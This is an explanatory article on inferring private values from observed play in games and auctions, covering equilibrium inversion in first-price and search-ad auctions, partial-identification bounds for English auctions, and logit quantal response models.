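# Inferring players' private utilities from their observed actions: equilibrium, quantal response and quantal regret

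## What does the analyst see, and what has to be inferred?

Inferring private utilities from observed play is a problem in game theory and econometrics. The analyst has a record of what people did in a strategic situation, such as their bids in a series of auctions, and wants to know how much they valued the possible outcomes. Game theorists usually work in the other direction, starting from what each person wants and predicting how everyone will behave. The usual way to infer utilities is to assume that behaviour is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour, and then work out what people must have wanted. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed alternatives that make weaker assumptions about how people behave.

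Online advertising is the standard example. When someone types a query into a search engine, the company auctions the advertising positions on the results page, and each advertiser bids an amount per click. The company records every bid. It does not see each advertiser's private value, the amount a click is worth to that advertiser, which the advertiser may know only roughly. Nisan and Noti (2018) point out in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* that the company needs these values to judge how well its auction works. Suppose a florist bids $3 and outranks a hotel that bids $2.50. If a click is worth $4 to the florist and $8 to the hotel, the better position has gone to the wrong advertiser, but the company cannot tell this from the bids. The company also cannot forecast the effect of new rules by replaying old bids, because advertisers will bid differently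 once the rules change.

In 2008, Yahoo! wanted to reset its reserve prices, the lowest bids it would accept. The best reserve price depends on how values are spread among advertisers, which Yahoo! had to infer from their bids. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how the company did this for 461,648 keywords. Yahoo! assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), simulated the equilibrium bids that each candidate distribution would produce, and kept the candidate whose simulated bids best matched the real ones in number, average and spread. For most keywords in the experiment, it then moved the reserve price about halfway from the old 10 cents to the level the estimates implied.

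Revenue rose by about 2.7% compared with a control group, after a correction for changes in search volume. But it fell by 9.2% on keywords whose estimated best reserve price was under 20 cents, and by 2.2% on keywords with fewer than ten searches a day. Ostrovsky and Schwarz speculate that advertisers spend little time on their bids for rare keywords, which would make the theory a poor guide there. The experiment tested the reserve prices, but it tested the values behind them only indirectly, because Yahoo! never learned what the clicks were worth to advertisers.

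### Three auction rules

How much a bid reveals depends on what the winner has to pay, and three payment rules recur in this literature. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) compare them using three advertisers and two positions. The top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to the third. Suppose for now that each bids exactly that value. Under every rule, the $10 advertiser gets the top position, the $4 advertiser gets the lower one and the $2 advertiser gets nothing, but the payments differ.

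| Rule | What an advertiser pays | $10 advertiser, per hour | $4 advertiser, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid, for each click | $2,000 | $400 |
| Generalized second-price (GSP) | The next-highest bid, for each click | $800 | $200 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | What its presence costs the other bidders, going by their bids | $600 | $200 |

The VCG payment is $600 because, without the $10 advertiser, the $4 advertiser would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth $400 to it, and the $2 advertiser would get the lower position, with 100 clicks worth $200 to it.

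Nobody would bid this way in a first-price auction, since paying $10 for a click worth $10 leaves no profit. Instead, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position, the $10 advertiser bids just $2.02 to stay above it, the $4 advertiser raises its bid to $2.03, and so on. Overture, the company that introduced pay-per-click auctions in 1997, used this rule and found that bids did not settle.

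Under VCG, by contrast, an advertiser's dominant strategy is to bid its true value, which means that doing so is best whatever the others do. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, therefore describe VCG bids as "true structural parameters", which don't change when the company changes other features of the auction. If advertisers follow the theory, the analyst can treat each bid as the advertiser's value.

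GSP looks similar but lacks this property. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium in the example above, but it stops being one when Edelman and colleagues raise the lower position from 100 clicks to 199. The top advertiser then earns 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour if it bids its value of $10, but 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 if it bids $3 and drops to the lower position. So advertisers have reason to bid less than their values, and how much less depends on the other bids and on the clicks each position attracts. The analyst therefore needs a theory of how people bid to infer a value from a GSP bid.

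Much of the field data comes from GSP auctions. Google introduced the rule in February 2002, and in 2014 Varian and Harris reported that Google and Microsoft both used it for search advertising, while Facebook used VCG. Working versions are a little more complicated than the table shows. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies Microsoft auctions in which the company multiplies each bid by a score for the advertiser, ranks advertisers by the product, and charges each one the smallest bid that would have kept its position.

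### A small game with one payoff missing

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a utility for each player at every combination of actions. The utility is a number for how good the outcome is for that player. Nisan and Noti introduce the estimation problem with a game in which a row player chooses Up or Down and a column player chooses Left or Right. The table gives the row player's utility at each combination and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the players chose it.

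| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | x (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| **Down** | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

The analyst knows everything in the table except x, the row player's private value for Up-Left. The percentages come from one session of a laboratory experiment in which people played the game for 200 rounds. The experimenters had set x to 10, so the reader can judge each method by how close its estimate is to 10.

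The four percentages are the action distribution, which records how often players chose each action or combination of actions. Adding them by row and column gives 11% of rounds in which the row player went Up and 68% in which the column player went Left. A player using a mixed strategy picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as Left with probability 0.68 and Right with probability 0.32. Against that strategy, the expected utility of each of the row player's actions is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility of Down is 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32, and that of Up is 0.68 times x, or 6.80 if x is 10.

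A best response is an action with the highest expected utility against what the others do. With x at 10, Down is the best response by a wide margin. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is best responding to the others. The textbook example is matching pennies, in which two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. The game's only equilibrium is for both to show heads at random half the time, since neither can then gain by showing one face more often.

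Regret applies a similar test to a whole history of play. It is the average utility a player would have gained by sticking to the best single action throughout, minus the average utility the player obtained, with the other players' actions left exactly as they were. For player *i* over *T* rounds, Nisan and Noti write it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{regret}_i(v)=\max_{a'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a',a_{-i}^{t};v)\;-\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_i^{t},a_{-i}^{t};v)$$

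Here $a_i^t$ is the player's action in round $t$, $a_{-i}^t$ is everyone else's actions in that round, and $u_i$ is the player's utility if the private value is $v$. The maximum is over the actions $a'$ that the player could have repeated in every round. Regret can be negative if the player timed changes of action well.

In the small game, with x at 10, the row player earned on average 0.07 × 10 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.61 × 9 + 0.28 × 10 = 8.99 a round. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32 and always playing Up 6.80, so the regret is 9.32 − 8.99 = 0.33. If x had been 20, the same actions would have earned 9.69 a round and always playing Up would have earned 13.60, a regret of 3.91. Both calculations use the same observed behaviour and differ only in the private value x, so an analyst who does not know x can still compute the regret for any candidate value.

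### What the data could pin down

None of these calculations produces an estimate of x unless the analyst also assumes something about how people choose. This is structural estimation, which means estimating hidden quantities by assuming a model of how they produce the observed behaviour. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) sets up the task in a form that suits many models. The inputs are the observed frequencies and all the payoffs but one, and the output is an estimate of the missing payoff.

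The model has to include whatever the players care about. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, which analyses a field experiment at a large publisher, reports evidence that advertisers needed some minimum number of ad showings for their campaigns to reach enough people. Its model of bidding therefore includes that requirement. An analyst who left it out could see a bid made to reach the minimum and wrongly infer that each showing was worth more to the advertiser.

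Even with a model, the data may not determine the hidden quantity. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data would determine it exactly, narrow it to a set of possibilities, or leave it open. (The word has acquired many senses, and Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for it in econometrics.) A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the action distribution, but if two private values would lead to the same distribution, further play cannot distinguish them.

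Without restrictions on the payoffs, observed behaviour does not determine them. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that a game in which every outcome gives every player a payoff of zero is compatible with any equilibrium, because a player who is indifferent between all outcomes is always best responding. Analysts usually restrict the payoffs to a simple family or adopt a rule for choosing among the candidates. Barbara and colleagues instead estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the behaviour and leave the choice to whoever uses the estimates.

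A subtler ambiguity remains even when someone can change the players' incentives. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) concludes that a mediator who offers players payments can learn their utilities only up to terms that do not depend on the player's own action. For example, adding 5 to both of the row player's payoffs under Left changes Up-Left from x to x + 5 and Down-Left from 9 to 14, but Down's advantage over Up stays the same whatever the column player does. The row player's choices can therefore reveal how x compares with the payoff at Down-Left, but not the level of either.

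This difficulty doesn't arise in the small game because the analyst already knows that the payoff from Down-Left is 9. In auctions, analysts usually avoid it by adopting the convention that an advertiser who wins nothing and pays nothing has a utility of zero, and by measuring utility in money.

The highest bidder in a simple GSP auction could bid more without changing anyone's position or payment, so equilibrium theory does not determine a unique value for that bid. According to Ostrovsky and Schwarz, Yahoo! left the top bid out of its averages for this reason.

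### Observed frequencies and best response

Two separate criticisms of equilibrium-based estimation are often made together. The first is about how to calculate payoffs. To work out what Up is worth to the row player, the analyst needs to know how often the column player goes Left. The analyst could solve for the game's equilibrium under each candidate value of x and use the frequency it predicts, or use the 68% observed in the data. Critics say analysts should use the observed frequency. Solving for an equilibrium can be hard, a game can have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them, and the data already record how the opponents behaved.

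The other criticism is that analysts should not assume players best respond, because people make mistakes, are still learning, or do not find small gains worth the trouble.

In the standard method in economics, as Nekipelov and colleagues describe it, the analyst takes the distribution of actions from the data, assumes that each player best responds to it, and inverts the best response to recover the player's private value. The analyst does not have to solve for an equilibrium but still assumes that the players are in one, because players who all best respond to what the others are actually doing are in a Nash equilibrium by definition. In the small game, the analyst can calculate from the observed 68% that Down beat Up by 2.52 a round when x was 10, but this does not explain why the row players still went Up in 11% of rounds.

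The other combinations exist too. Yahoo!'s procedure solved for equilibrium bids and assumed best response. Noti's estimator uses the opponents' observed frequencies and drops best response, assuming only that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. An analyst can also drop best response and still solve for an equilibrium in which players err in a specified way and allow for each other's errors.

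This matters when comparing methods. Suppose an estimator that uses observed frequencies and allows for mistakes recovers players' utilities more accurately than one that solves for a Nash equilibrium. The improvement could come from using observed frequencies to calculate payoffs, from allowing for mistakes, or from both. Separating these effects requires a comparison that changes only one of them at a time.

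## How does assuming equilibrium reveal utilities, and when does it mislead?

The calculation for inferring a private value from an assumed equilibrium differs by game, but it is short enough to do by hand for the small game, first-price auctions and ad auctions.

### Indifference in the small game

The row players went Up in 11% of rounds and Down in 89%. In a Nash equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if both have the same expected utility, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse one. Write *p* for the probability that the column player goes Left. Up then earns *px* on average, Down earns 9*p* + 10(1 − *p*), and setting the two equal gives

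$$p\,x=9p+10(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{10}{x+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{10}{p}-1.$$

The column players played Left in 68% of rounds, so Nisan and Noti estimate a value of 10/0.68 − 1, or about 13.7, when the true value is 10.

This calculation doesn't use the row players' own frequencies, 11% and 89%. The estimate would be 13.7 whether they had gone Up in half the rounds or in one round out of 200. If they had never gone Up, the analyst could conclude only that *x* was at most 13.7, since a higher *x* would have made Up the better action. In a mixed equilibrium, the row player's frequencies have to keep the column player indifferent, so they depend on the column player's payoffs.

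The error arises because an analyst who assumes equilibrium has to conclude that Up was exactly as good as Down. With *x* at 10, the column player would have to go Left 91% of the time to make the row player indifferent. At the observed 68%, Down was clearly better, and the row players chose it almost nine times out of ten. An analyst who allowed for mistakes could infer from the rarity of Up that it was the worse action, which would put *x* below 13.7.

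### Inverting bids in a first-price auction

In a sealed-bid first-price auction for a single item, bidders bid without seeing anyone else's bid. In the standard model, each of the *n* bidders knows their own value but not the others', and all the values are independent draws from one distribution. Analysts usually assume a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players who lack information about each other. Each bidder has a rule for turning values into bids, and that rule is a best response, on average, to the others' rules.

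Let *G*(*b*) be the probability that any one rival bids less than *b*, and let *g*(*b*) be the density of bids at *b*, which is roughly the share of bids that fall within a one-dollar interval there. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* outbids all *n* − 1 rivals with probability *G*(*b*) to the power *n* − 1, and earns *v* − *b* on winning. The expected profit is

$$\pi(b)=(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}.$$

At the best bid, the gain from winning slightly more often exactly offsets the loss from paying slightly more. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives

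$$(v-b)(n-1)\,G(b)^{n-2}g(b)=G(b)^{n-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The last term is the bidder's shading, the amount by which the bid falls short of the value. The right-hand side depends only on the recorded bids and the number of bidders. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that these data identify the distribution of private values without assuming its shape. The analyst estimates *G* and *g* by smoothing the observed bids, applies the formula to each bid, and then estimates the distribution from the resulting values.

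Suppose four bidders compete in each auction and the record shows bids spread evenly between $0 and $60. At a bid of $45, 75% of bids are lower, and each one-dollar interval contains one-sixtieth of all bids. The shading is 0.75 ÷ (3 × 1/60) = $15, so the bidder's value is $60. For a bidder with that value, bidding $45 wins 42% of the time and earns $6.33 on average, more than the $5.93 from bidding $40 or the $5.79 from bidding $50. With two bidders instead of four, the same bid and distribution would imply a value of $90.

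The analyst uses the observed distribution *G* to avoid solving a differential equation for the equilibrium. But the formula holds only if every bid is an exact best response to *G*.

### Incremental clicks in an ad auction

In a GSP auction, a higher position brings more clicks but raises the price of every click. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) uses this trade-off to infer bidders' values. The following made-up example has three positions.

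| Position | Clicks per day | Price per click | Cost per day | Cost of each extra click, compared with the position below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $1.60 | $480 | $2.40 |
| 2 | 200 | $1.20 | $240 | $1.90 |
| 3 | 100 | $0.50 | $50 | $0.50 |

Moving from position 2 to position 1 would bring 100 more clicks and cost $240 more, or $2.40 per extra click. The advertiser in position 2 did not buy those clicks, so a click is worth at most $2.40 to it. It did buy the 100 clicks that separate position 2 from position 3, at $1.90 each, so a click is worth at least $1.90. If position *s* brings $x_s$ clicks at a price of $p_s$ each, the general rule is

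$$\frac{p_{s-1}x_{s-1}-p_sx_s}{x_{s-1}-x_s}\;\ge\;v_s\;\ge\;\frac{p_sx_s-p_{s+1}x_{s+1}}{x_s-x_{s+1}}.$$

For the advertiser at the top, the rule gives only a lower limit, which is $2.40 here.

These limits hold in what Varian calls a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which no advertiser would prefer another position at the price its occupant now pays. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires less, because the second advertiser has to outbid the first to take the top position, and would then pay the first advertiser's bid instead of $1.60. If that bid is $3, the extra 100 clicks cost $660, and the second advertiser would stay where it is even if a click were worth $6.60. The range for its value per click grows from $1.90–$2.40 to $1.90–$6.60.

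Varian's model treats each search as a separate auction in which the advertisers know what they are facing. Athey and Nekipelov (2010), in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions*, object that searches arrive faster than advertisers can change their bids. One bid applies to many searches, while the competing ads and the search engine's quality scores vary from one search to the next. A slightly higher bid therefore wins a better position in some searches and changes nothing in others, so the expected number of clicks, *Q*(*b*), and the expected cost, *C*(*b*), both rise smoothly with the bid. The advertiser chooses the bid that maximises *vQ*(*b*) − *C*(*b*), and at that bid

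$$v=\frac{C'(b)}{Q'(b)}.$$

In equilibrium, an advertiser's value for a click equals the click's marginal cost. Suppose that raising its bid from $1.60 to $1.70 would bring ten more clicks a day and cost $21.50 more. The advertiser's value is then about $2.15 per click, since it would have bid more if clicks were worth more and less if they were worth less. Its average price per click could still be only $1.20, because a higher bid also raises the price of the clicks it was already getting.

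Athey and Nekipelov applied this rule to three search phrases that together were searched more than 500,000 times a week. They simulated the click and cost curves from the recorded bids, scores and sets of competitors, and got one value for each advertisement. Where the scores vary too little to produce smooth curves, the rule gives a range of values instead.

Because all three calculations take the opponents' behaviour from the data, some objections to the equilibrium assumption do them more damage than others.

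### Do people reach an equilibrium?

Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, concede that the equilibrium assumption looks implausible on its face. It requires bidders in a first-price auction to bid according to the solution of a complicated differential equation, and even a firm believer in rationality might object to that. Nisan and Noti (2018) report experimental evidence that supports the objection in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, where players in an ad-auction experiment never settled on stable bids.

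Nekipelov and colleagues add that a search-advertising market may change too quickly for anyone to find an equilibrium. Advertisers keep launching new ads and dropping weak ones, search terms gain and lose popularity, and the search engine runs its own experiments. A best response to last week's bids may be a poor choice this week, so a sensible advertiser might not best respond to the observed distribution.

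Defenders of the assumption reply that bidders don't have to solve the differential equation. In the example with four bidders, someone who knew roughly how often each bid wins could find $45 by comparing a few alternatives. Varian notes that Google reported clicks hour by hour, so a few days of experimenting gave an advertiser good estimates of what each bid would bring. He adds that specialist companies managed bids for advertisers who did not want to do this themselves. On this view, equilibrium is an approximation that improves with experience. It should work best for advertisers with a lot at stake in stable auctions, and worst for rare keywords, which is where Yahoo!'s new reserve prices lost money.

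But players can come close to the best profit while their bids give a poor estimate of their values. In the four-bidder example, a bidder with a value of $60 who bids $40 instead of $45 gives up 40 cents of expected profit, about 6%. The formula then gives a value of $53.33, 11% too low. A bid of $50 costs the bidder about 9% of the expected profit and gives an estimate of $66.67, 11% too high. Profit barely changes near the best bid, so bidders have little reason to correct small errors, but each dollar of error changes the inferred value by $1.33.

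### Which equilibrium?

When a game has several equilibria, assuming that people play one of them may be too indefinite to give an estimate. Nisan and Noti list some of the choices an analyst faces: pure or mixed strategies, correlated or independent play, and, if players are uncertain about each other, which beliefs they started with. For example, Borgers, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*, found many Nash equilibria in the version of the GSP auction that Overture ran in 2004. Excluding weakly dominated bids, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, did not in general leave a single equilibrium.

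The estimate can depend on which equilibrium is assumed. In the example with three positions, the second advertiser's value lies between $1.90 and $2.40 in a symmetric equilibrium. Varian suggests that an advertiser might reasonably make the highest bid that could not leave it worse off if it happened to move up a position. If every advertiser bids this way, the second one's value is exactly $2.40. He also considers a defensive rule, under which each advertiser bids as high as it can without making the one above prefer to move down. The value is then $1.90. Varian finds the argument for the first rule more compelling, but it is impossible to determine from the bids alone which rule the advertisers followed.

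Athey and Nekipelov address this problem by modeling the auction more realistically. In their model, the scores and competitors that each bid faces vary, and only one equilibrium exists under certain conditions. The main condition is that scores vary enough, relative to the gaps between bids, to make an advertiser's position uncertain. They report evidence that the three search phrases in their data met these conditions.

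Multiple equilibria also matter less when the analyst infers values from the opponents' observed behaviour. The marginal-cost rule uses the clicks and costs an advertiser actually faced, so the analyst does not need to know which equilibrium the other advertisers were playing. The rule would give wrong values if the advertisers had played one equilibrium in some weeks and another in others, because the pooled data would describe a mixture of bids that nobody ever faced. Nekipelov and colleagues consider multiple equilibria a greater difficulty in dynamic games, where players' actions also affect later rounds. Analysts of those games usually add an assumption about which kind of equilibrium the players reach.

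### What do the players know?

A player's best response depends on what it believes about the others. Varian's main model assumes that advertisers know the clicks each position brings and the bids they have to beat. He accepts that no advertiser knows all of this, but thinks the assumption is a reasonable first approximation because advertisers can experiment and because Google offered a tool that predicted clicks and costs. In Athey and Nekipelov's model, an advertiser needs to know only how its own bid affects its expected clicks and costs, not who its rivals are or what a click is worth to them.

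Nekipelov and colleagues doubt that advertisers in such a changeable market have correct beliefs even about this. If their beliefs are wrong, the formulas can still work, but the analyst has to use the distribution each bidder believed in instead of the one in the data. In Bajari and Hortacsu's model of first-price auctions, for example, bidders estimate *G* from the bids they have seen so far and choose the best bid against that estimate. The analyst then has to reconstruct which bids each bidder had seen before making each bid. Bajari and Hortacsu could do this because their data came from an experiment in which all the bids were announced after every auction. But in many real procurement auctions, where companies compete for contracts, the organisers publish only the winning bid or a rough summary.

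Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, keep the equilibrium assumption but drop most of the assumptions about what bidders know. They look for every distribution of values that could have produced the observed bids in equilibrium, given some information the bidders might have had. This may leave the analyst with a set of possible distributions instead of one.

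### Errors in the model of behaviour

If the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too, and more data will not correct them. In the four-bidder example, the formula assumes that bidders care only about average profit. If they are instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of profit, they bid closer to their values because they would accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. The shading term then halves, so a bid of $45 implies a value of $52.50 instead of $60.

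This matters in practice because bids in first-price auction experiments tend to be higher than the standard model predicts. Risk aversion is one proposed explanation, but Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some people in experiments may simply enjoy winning. They therefore also estimate a version of the formula in which bidders differ, which requires enough bids from each person to estimate a separate distribution. That version recovered the bidders' known values reasonably well.

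Economists who use equilibrium models answer that data can contradict the models' predictions. In Varian's model, the cost of each extra click must fall from the top position to the bottom. If it rose at some point, an advertiser would have passed up cheap clicks and bought expensive ones, and no set of values could explain its choice. To test this, Varian took 2,425 Google auctions with at least five ads each and calculated, for each auction, the smallest changes to the ads' quality scores that would make the data fit. These averaged 5.8%. He adjusted the quality scores because they are what advertisers find hardest to observe.

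For one keyword, he also reports the limits before any adjustment. The advertiser in the fourth position had a lower limit of 72 cents and an upper limit of 30 cents, and no value can satisfy both. After the adjustment, the limits were 60 and 61 cents. Small changes in the scores can therefore greatly change what the analyst concludes about an individual advertiser.

Athey and Nekipelov tested the same model more strictly by comparing the limits for one advertisement across different searches. More than a quarter of the auctions broke the rule that the cost of an extra click must fall. Among those that satisfied it, no advertisement had limits that all overlapped across searches, and even within a two-hour window they overlapped in only 5% of cases. The bids hardly changed in that time, and the value of a click is unlikely to have jumped up and down from one search to the next. Athey and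 Nekipelov concluded that the mistake was treating each bid as tailored to a single search. When they averaged the older model's limits over many searches, between 79% and 95% of the values from their own model fell within them.

Their own model passes its test, but the test is weaker. It requires the marginal cost of a click to rise with the number of clicks, which it did for every advertisement they studied. When that holds, any bid is optimal for some value. The first-price formula has a similar weakness. In equilibrium, inferred values must rise with bids, and in the four-bidder example they do so whether the analyst assumes that bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse. The test therefore cannot show whether a bidder's value is $60, as risk neutrality implies, or $52.50, as risk aversion implies.

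### Forecasting behaviour under new rules

Equilibrium is appealing largely because analysts can also use it to make forecasts from the values they infer. To forecast bids under new rules, a company needs both the values and a theory of how people with those values will behave, and equilibrium applies to any set of rules. According to Kim, Kim and Pal (2026), in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, specifying an equilibrium and inverting it is still the dominant way to estimate values in auctions without assuming the shape of their distribution. In search advertising, *Nonparametric estimation of sponsored search auctions and impact of Ad quality* (2024) also infers advertisers' maximum willingness to pay from a game-theoretic model of the auction.

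The analyst can't use observed frequencies to forecast behavior under new rules, because no data exist on how opponents will behave under them. The analyst has to solve for an equilibrium instead, and choose one if there are several. That choice can determine the forecast regardless of the data. Under the equilibrium that Edelman and colleagues selected for the GSP auction, advertisers get the same positions and pay the same amounts as under VCG, so an analyst who adopts it will always forecast that switching from one auction to the other changes neither.

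Athey and Nekipelov's model allows GSP and VCG to differ. They estimated that GSP was a few percent less efficient, meaning that clicks went less reliably to the advertisers who valued them most, and that switching to VCG would raise revenue for some search phrases and lower it for others. These forecasts depend on assuming equilibrium twice, first to infer advertisers' values and then to predict their bids under VCG.

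Bajari and Hortacsu warn that a model may recover values accurately but still forecast poorly if people take a long time to adjust to new rules. They also warn that a model may describe average behaviour well but give poor estimates of individual values.

### Bounds from two weak assumptions

In some auctions, the analyst can learn about values without assuming equilibrium. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) studies auctions in which people call out rising bids until nobody will go higher. In the standard model, each bidder holds down a button while the price climbs steadily and releases it when the price reaches their value, so every losing bid equals the loser's value. But real bidders call out when they like, sometimes jump well above the current price, and may say nothing if others push the price past their limit before they speak.

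Haile and Tamer replace the button model with two assumptions:

- Bidders do not bid more than they are willing to pay.
- Bidders do not let someone else win at a price they would be willing to beat.

Suppose the highest bids of three people are $80, $60 and $30, and each new bid must exceed the last by at least $5. By the first assumption, the person who stopped at $60 values the item at $60 or more. By the second, they value it at no more than $85, because otherwise they would have bid again. By the same reasoning, the person who stopped at $30 values it at between $30 and $85. The winner's value is at least $80. Under the button model, the two losers' values would be exactly $60 and $30.

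To infer the distribution of values from individual bids, Haile and Tamer assume that all values are independent draws from one distribution *F*. Suppose that in a series of two-bidder auctions with a negligible minimum increment, the winning bid is $100 or less in 36% of the auctions and the losing bid is $100 or less in 51%.

If the winning bid is at most $100, the loser's value is too, so at least one of the two values is that low in 36% of auctions or more. The chance that at least one of two independent values is $100 or less is 1 − (1 − *F*)², where *F* is the share of bidders with values that low, so *F* is at least 20%. Anyone whose value is $100 or less also bids $100 or less, so at least one value is that low in no more than 51% of auctions, and *F* is at most 30%. The analyst repeats the calculation at every price and for every number of bidders in the data, and keeps the tightest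 limits.

If the button model is correct, the two highest bids are practically equal. Both shares in the example would then be 36%, and both limits would be 20%. An analyst who uses the bounds therefore loses only some statistical precision when the standard theory is right. The bounds can also reveal a false assumption. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than chance would explain, bidders broke one of the two assumptions, or their values were not independent draws from one distribution.

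Haile and Tamer simulated auctions with six bidders to see what happens when bidding departs slightly from the button model. In one version, the minimum increment was 5% of the current price and nobody made jump bids. Even with 200 auctions and the correct family of distributions, the 90% confidence bands of an estimator that treated losing bids as values excluded the true distribution over most of the range. Jump bids made the estimates worse. An estimator that used only the winning bids did much better, but it also gave poor results when a quarter of the bids were jumps.

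Nekipelov and colleagues object that these bounds are often very wide in practice, but their width depends on the auctions. When Haile and Tamer applied their method to U.S. Forest Service sales of timber-harvesting contracts in Washington and Oregon, the median winning bid was $55,623 and the median gap between the two highest bids was only $309. The bounds on the distribution of values were therefore tight. Larger gaps, from big increments or late jump bids, would have widened the bounds.

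Even tight bounds on values can leave a practical question open. The Forest Service wanted to know how high to set its reserve prices, which averaged about $54 per thousand board feet. Assuming that each thousand board feet of harvested timber cost the Service $20, Haile and Tamer could say only that the most profitable reserve price lay between $62.40 and $109.65. The existing price was therefore below the profit-maximising level, but they could not say whether a large increase would raise profit, because a reserve price in the middle of the range could raise it by $6.67 per thousand board feet or lower it by $2.74.

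Haile and Tamer infer bidders' values without assuming equilibrium, but they do assume it when they predict the effects of a new policy. To work out what a new reserve price would earn, they rely on a theorem about revenue that applies when bidders play a Nash equilibrium.

The second assumption can also fail. Haile and Tamer note that in internet auctions with a fixed closing time, someone may place a winning bid at the last moment and leave others no time to respond. When sellers hold one auction after another, a bidder may let a car go at a price they would be willing to beat, in the hope of a better deal on the next one. For such sequences, Kim and colleagues instead assume that a losing bidder expects to gain at least as much from later auctions as from winning the current one.

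The weaker assumption allows a wider range of possible values. Suppose someone loses a car that sells for $8,000, and a second car, worth 60% as much to every bidder, comes up next. In a one-off auction, the loser's value for the first car would be at most about $8,000. With a second car to wait for, it could be as high as $20,000, because the loser may have expected to get the second car for almost nothing. If bidding on the second car starts at $4,000, the limit falls to $10,000. In simulated auctions of this kind, Haile and Tamer's original method gave lower bounds that were above the upper bounds, while the revised bounds remained informative. Kim and colleagues applied the revised bounds to wholesale used-car auctions in Korea and estimated that the option to wait reduced revenue in the first auction by 8–11%.

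Both sets of bounds depend on losers in an English auction seeing the price and being able to beat it. The row player in the small game and a bidder in a sealed-bid auction can't do this. To drop exact best response in those settings, an analyst needs a more general assumption about how people fall short of it. Nekipelov and colleagues assume low regret over the whole history of play. The older approach, which experimental economists had already used to explain behaviour in games, assumes that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

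## How do quantal response models work?

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied a statistical model of individual choice to games. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the model to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger. People tended to pick the stronger one, but their answers became more random as the difference shrank. In the version for games, players compare the expected utilities of their actions. They usually pick the better action when it is much better, and choose almost at random when the two are nearly equal.

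### From random terms to a choice rule

Suppose a player has two actions with expected utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. The player compares $u_1+\varepsilon_1/\lambda$ with $u_2+\varepsilon_2/\lambda$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are random terms that take new values at every choice. These terms can represent errors of judgement or temporary influences on the player's preferences that the analyst does not see. The higher the precision parameter $\lambda$, the less the random terms affect the choice.

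The player chooses action 1 when $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<\lambda(u_1-u_2)$. How often this happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. Normally distributed terms give the probit model, which has no simple formula. Most work on games uses an extreme value distribution, in which a random term falls below *z* with probability $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

Write *d* for $\lambda(u_1-u_2)$. If $\varepsilon_1$ equals *z*, the player chooses action 1 whenever $\varepsilon_2$ is below *z* + *d*. Averaging that probability over all values of *z*, and substituting *t* for $e^{-z}$, gives

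$$\Pr(1)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})\,\exp(-e^{-(z+d)})\,dz=\int_0^{\infty}e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Putting the utilities back in gives the logit rule:

$$\Pr(1)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_1}}{e^{\lambda u_1}+e^{\lambda u_2}}\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad \ln\frac{\Pr(1)}{\Pr(2)}=\lambda\,(u_1-u_2).$$

With more than two actions, the denominator has one term for each action. The second form is the useful one for inferring utilities because the logarithm of the odds of action 1 against action 2 (the ratio of their probabilities) is proportional to the difference in their utilities.

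This table shows how often a player who follows the logit rule chooses the worse of two actions.

| Utility lost by choosing the worse action | Precision 0 | Precision 0.5 | Precision 1.05 | Precision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 37% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 11% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.03% |

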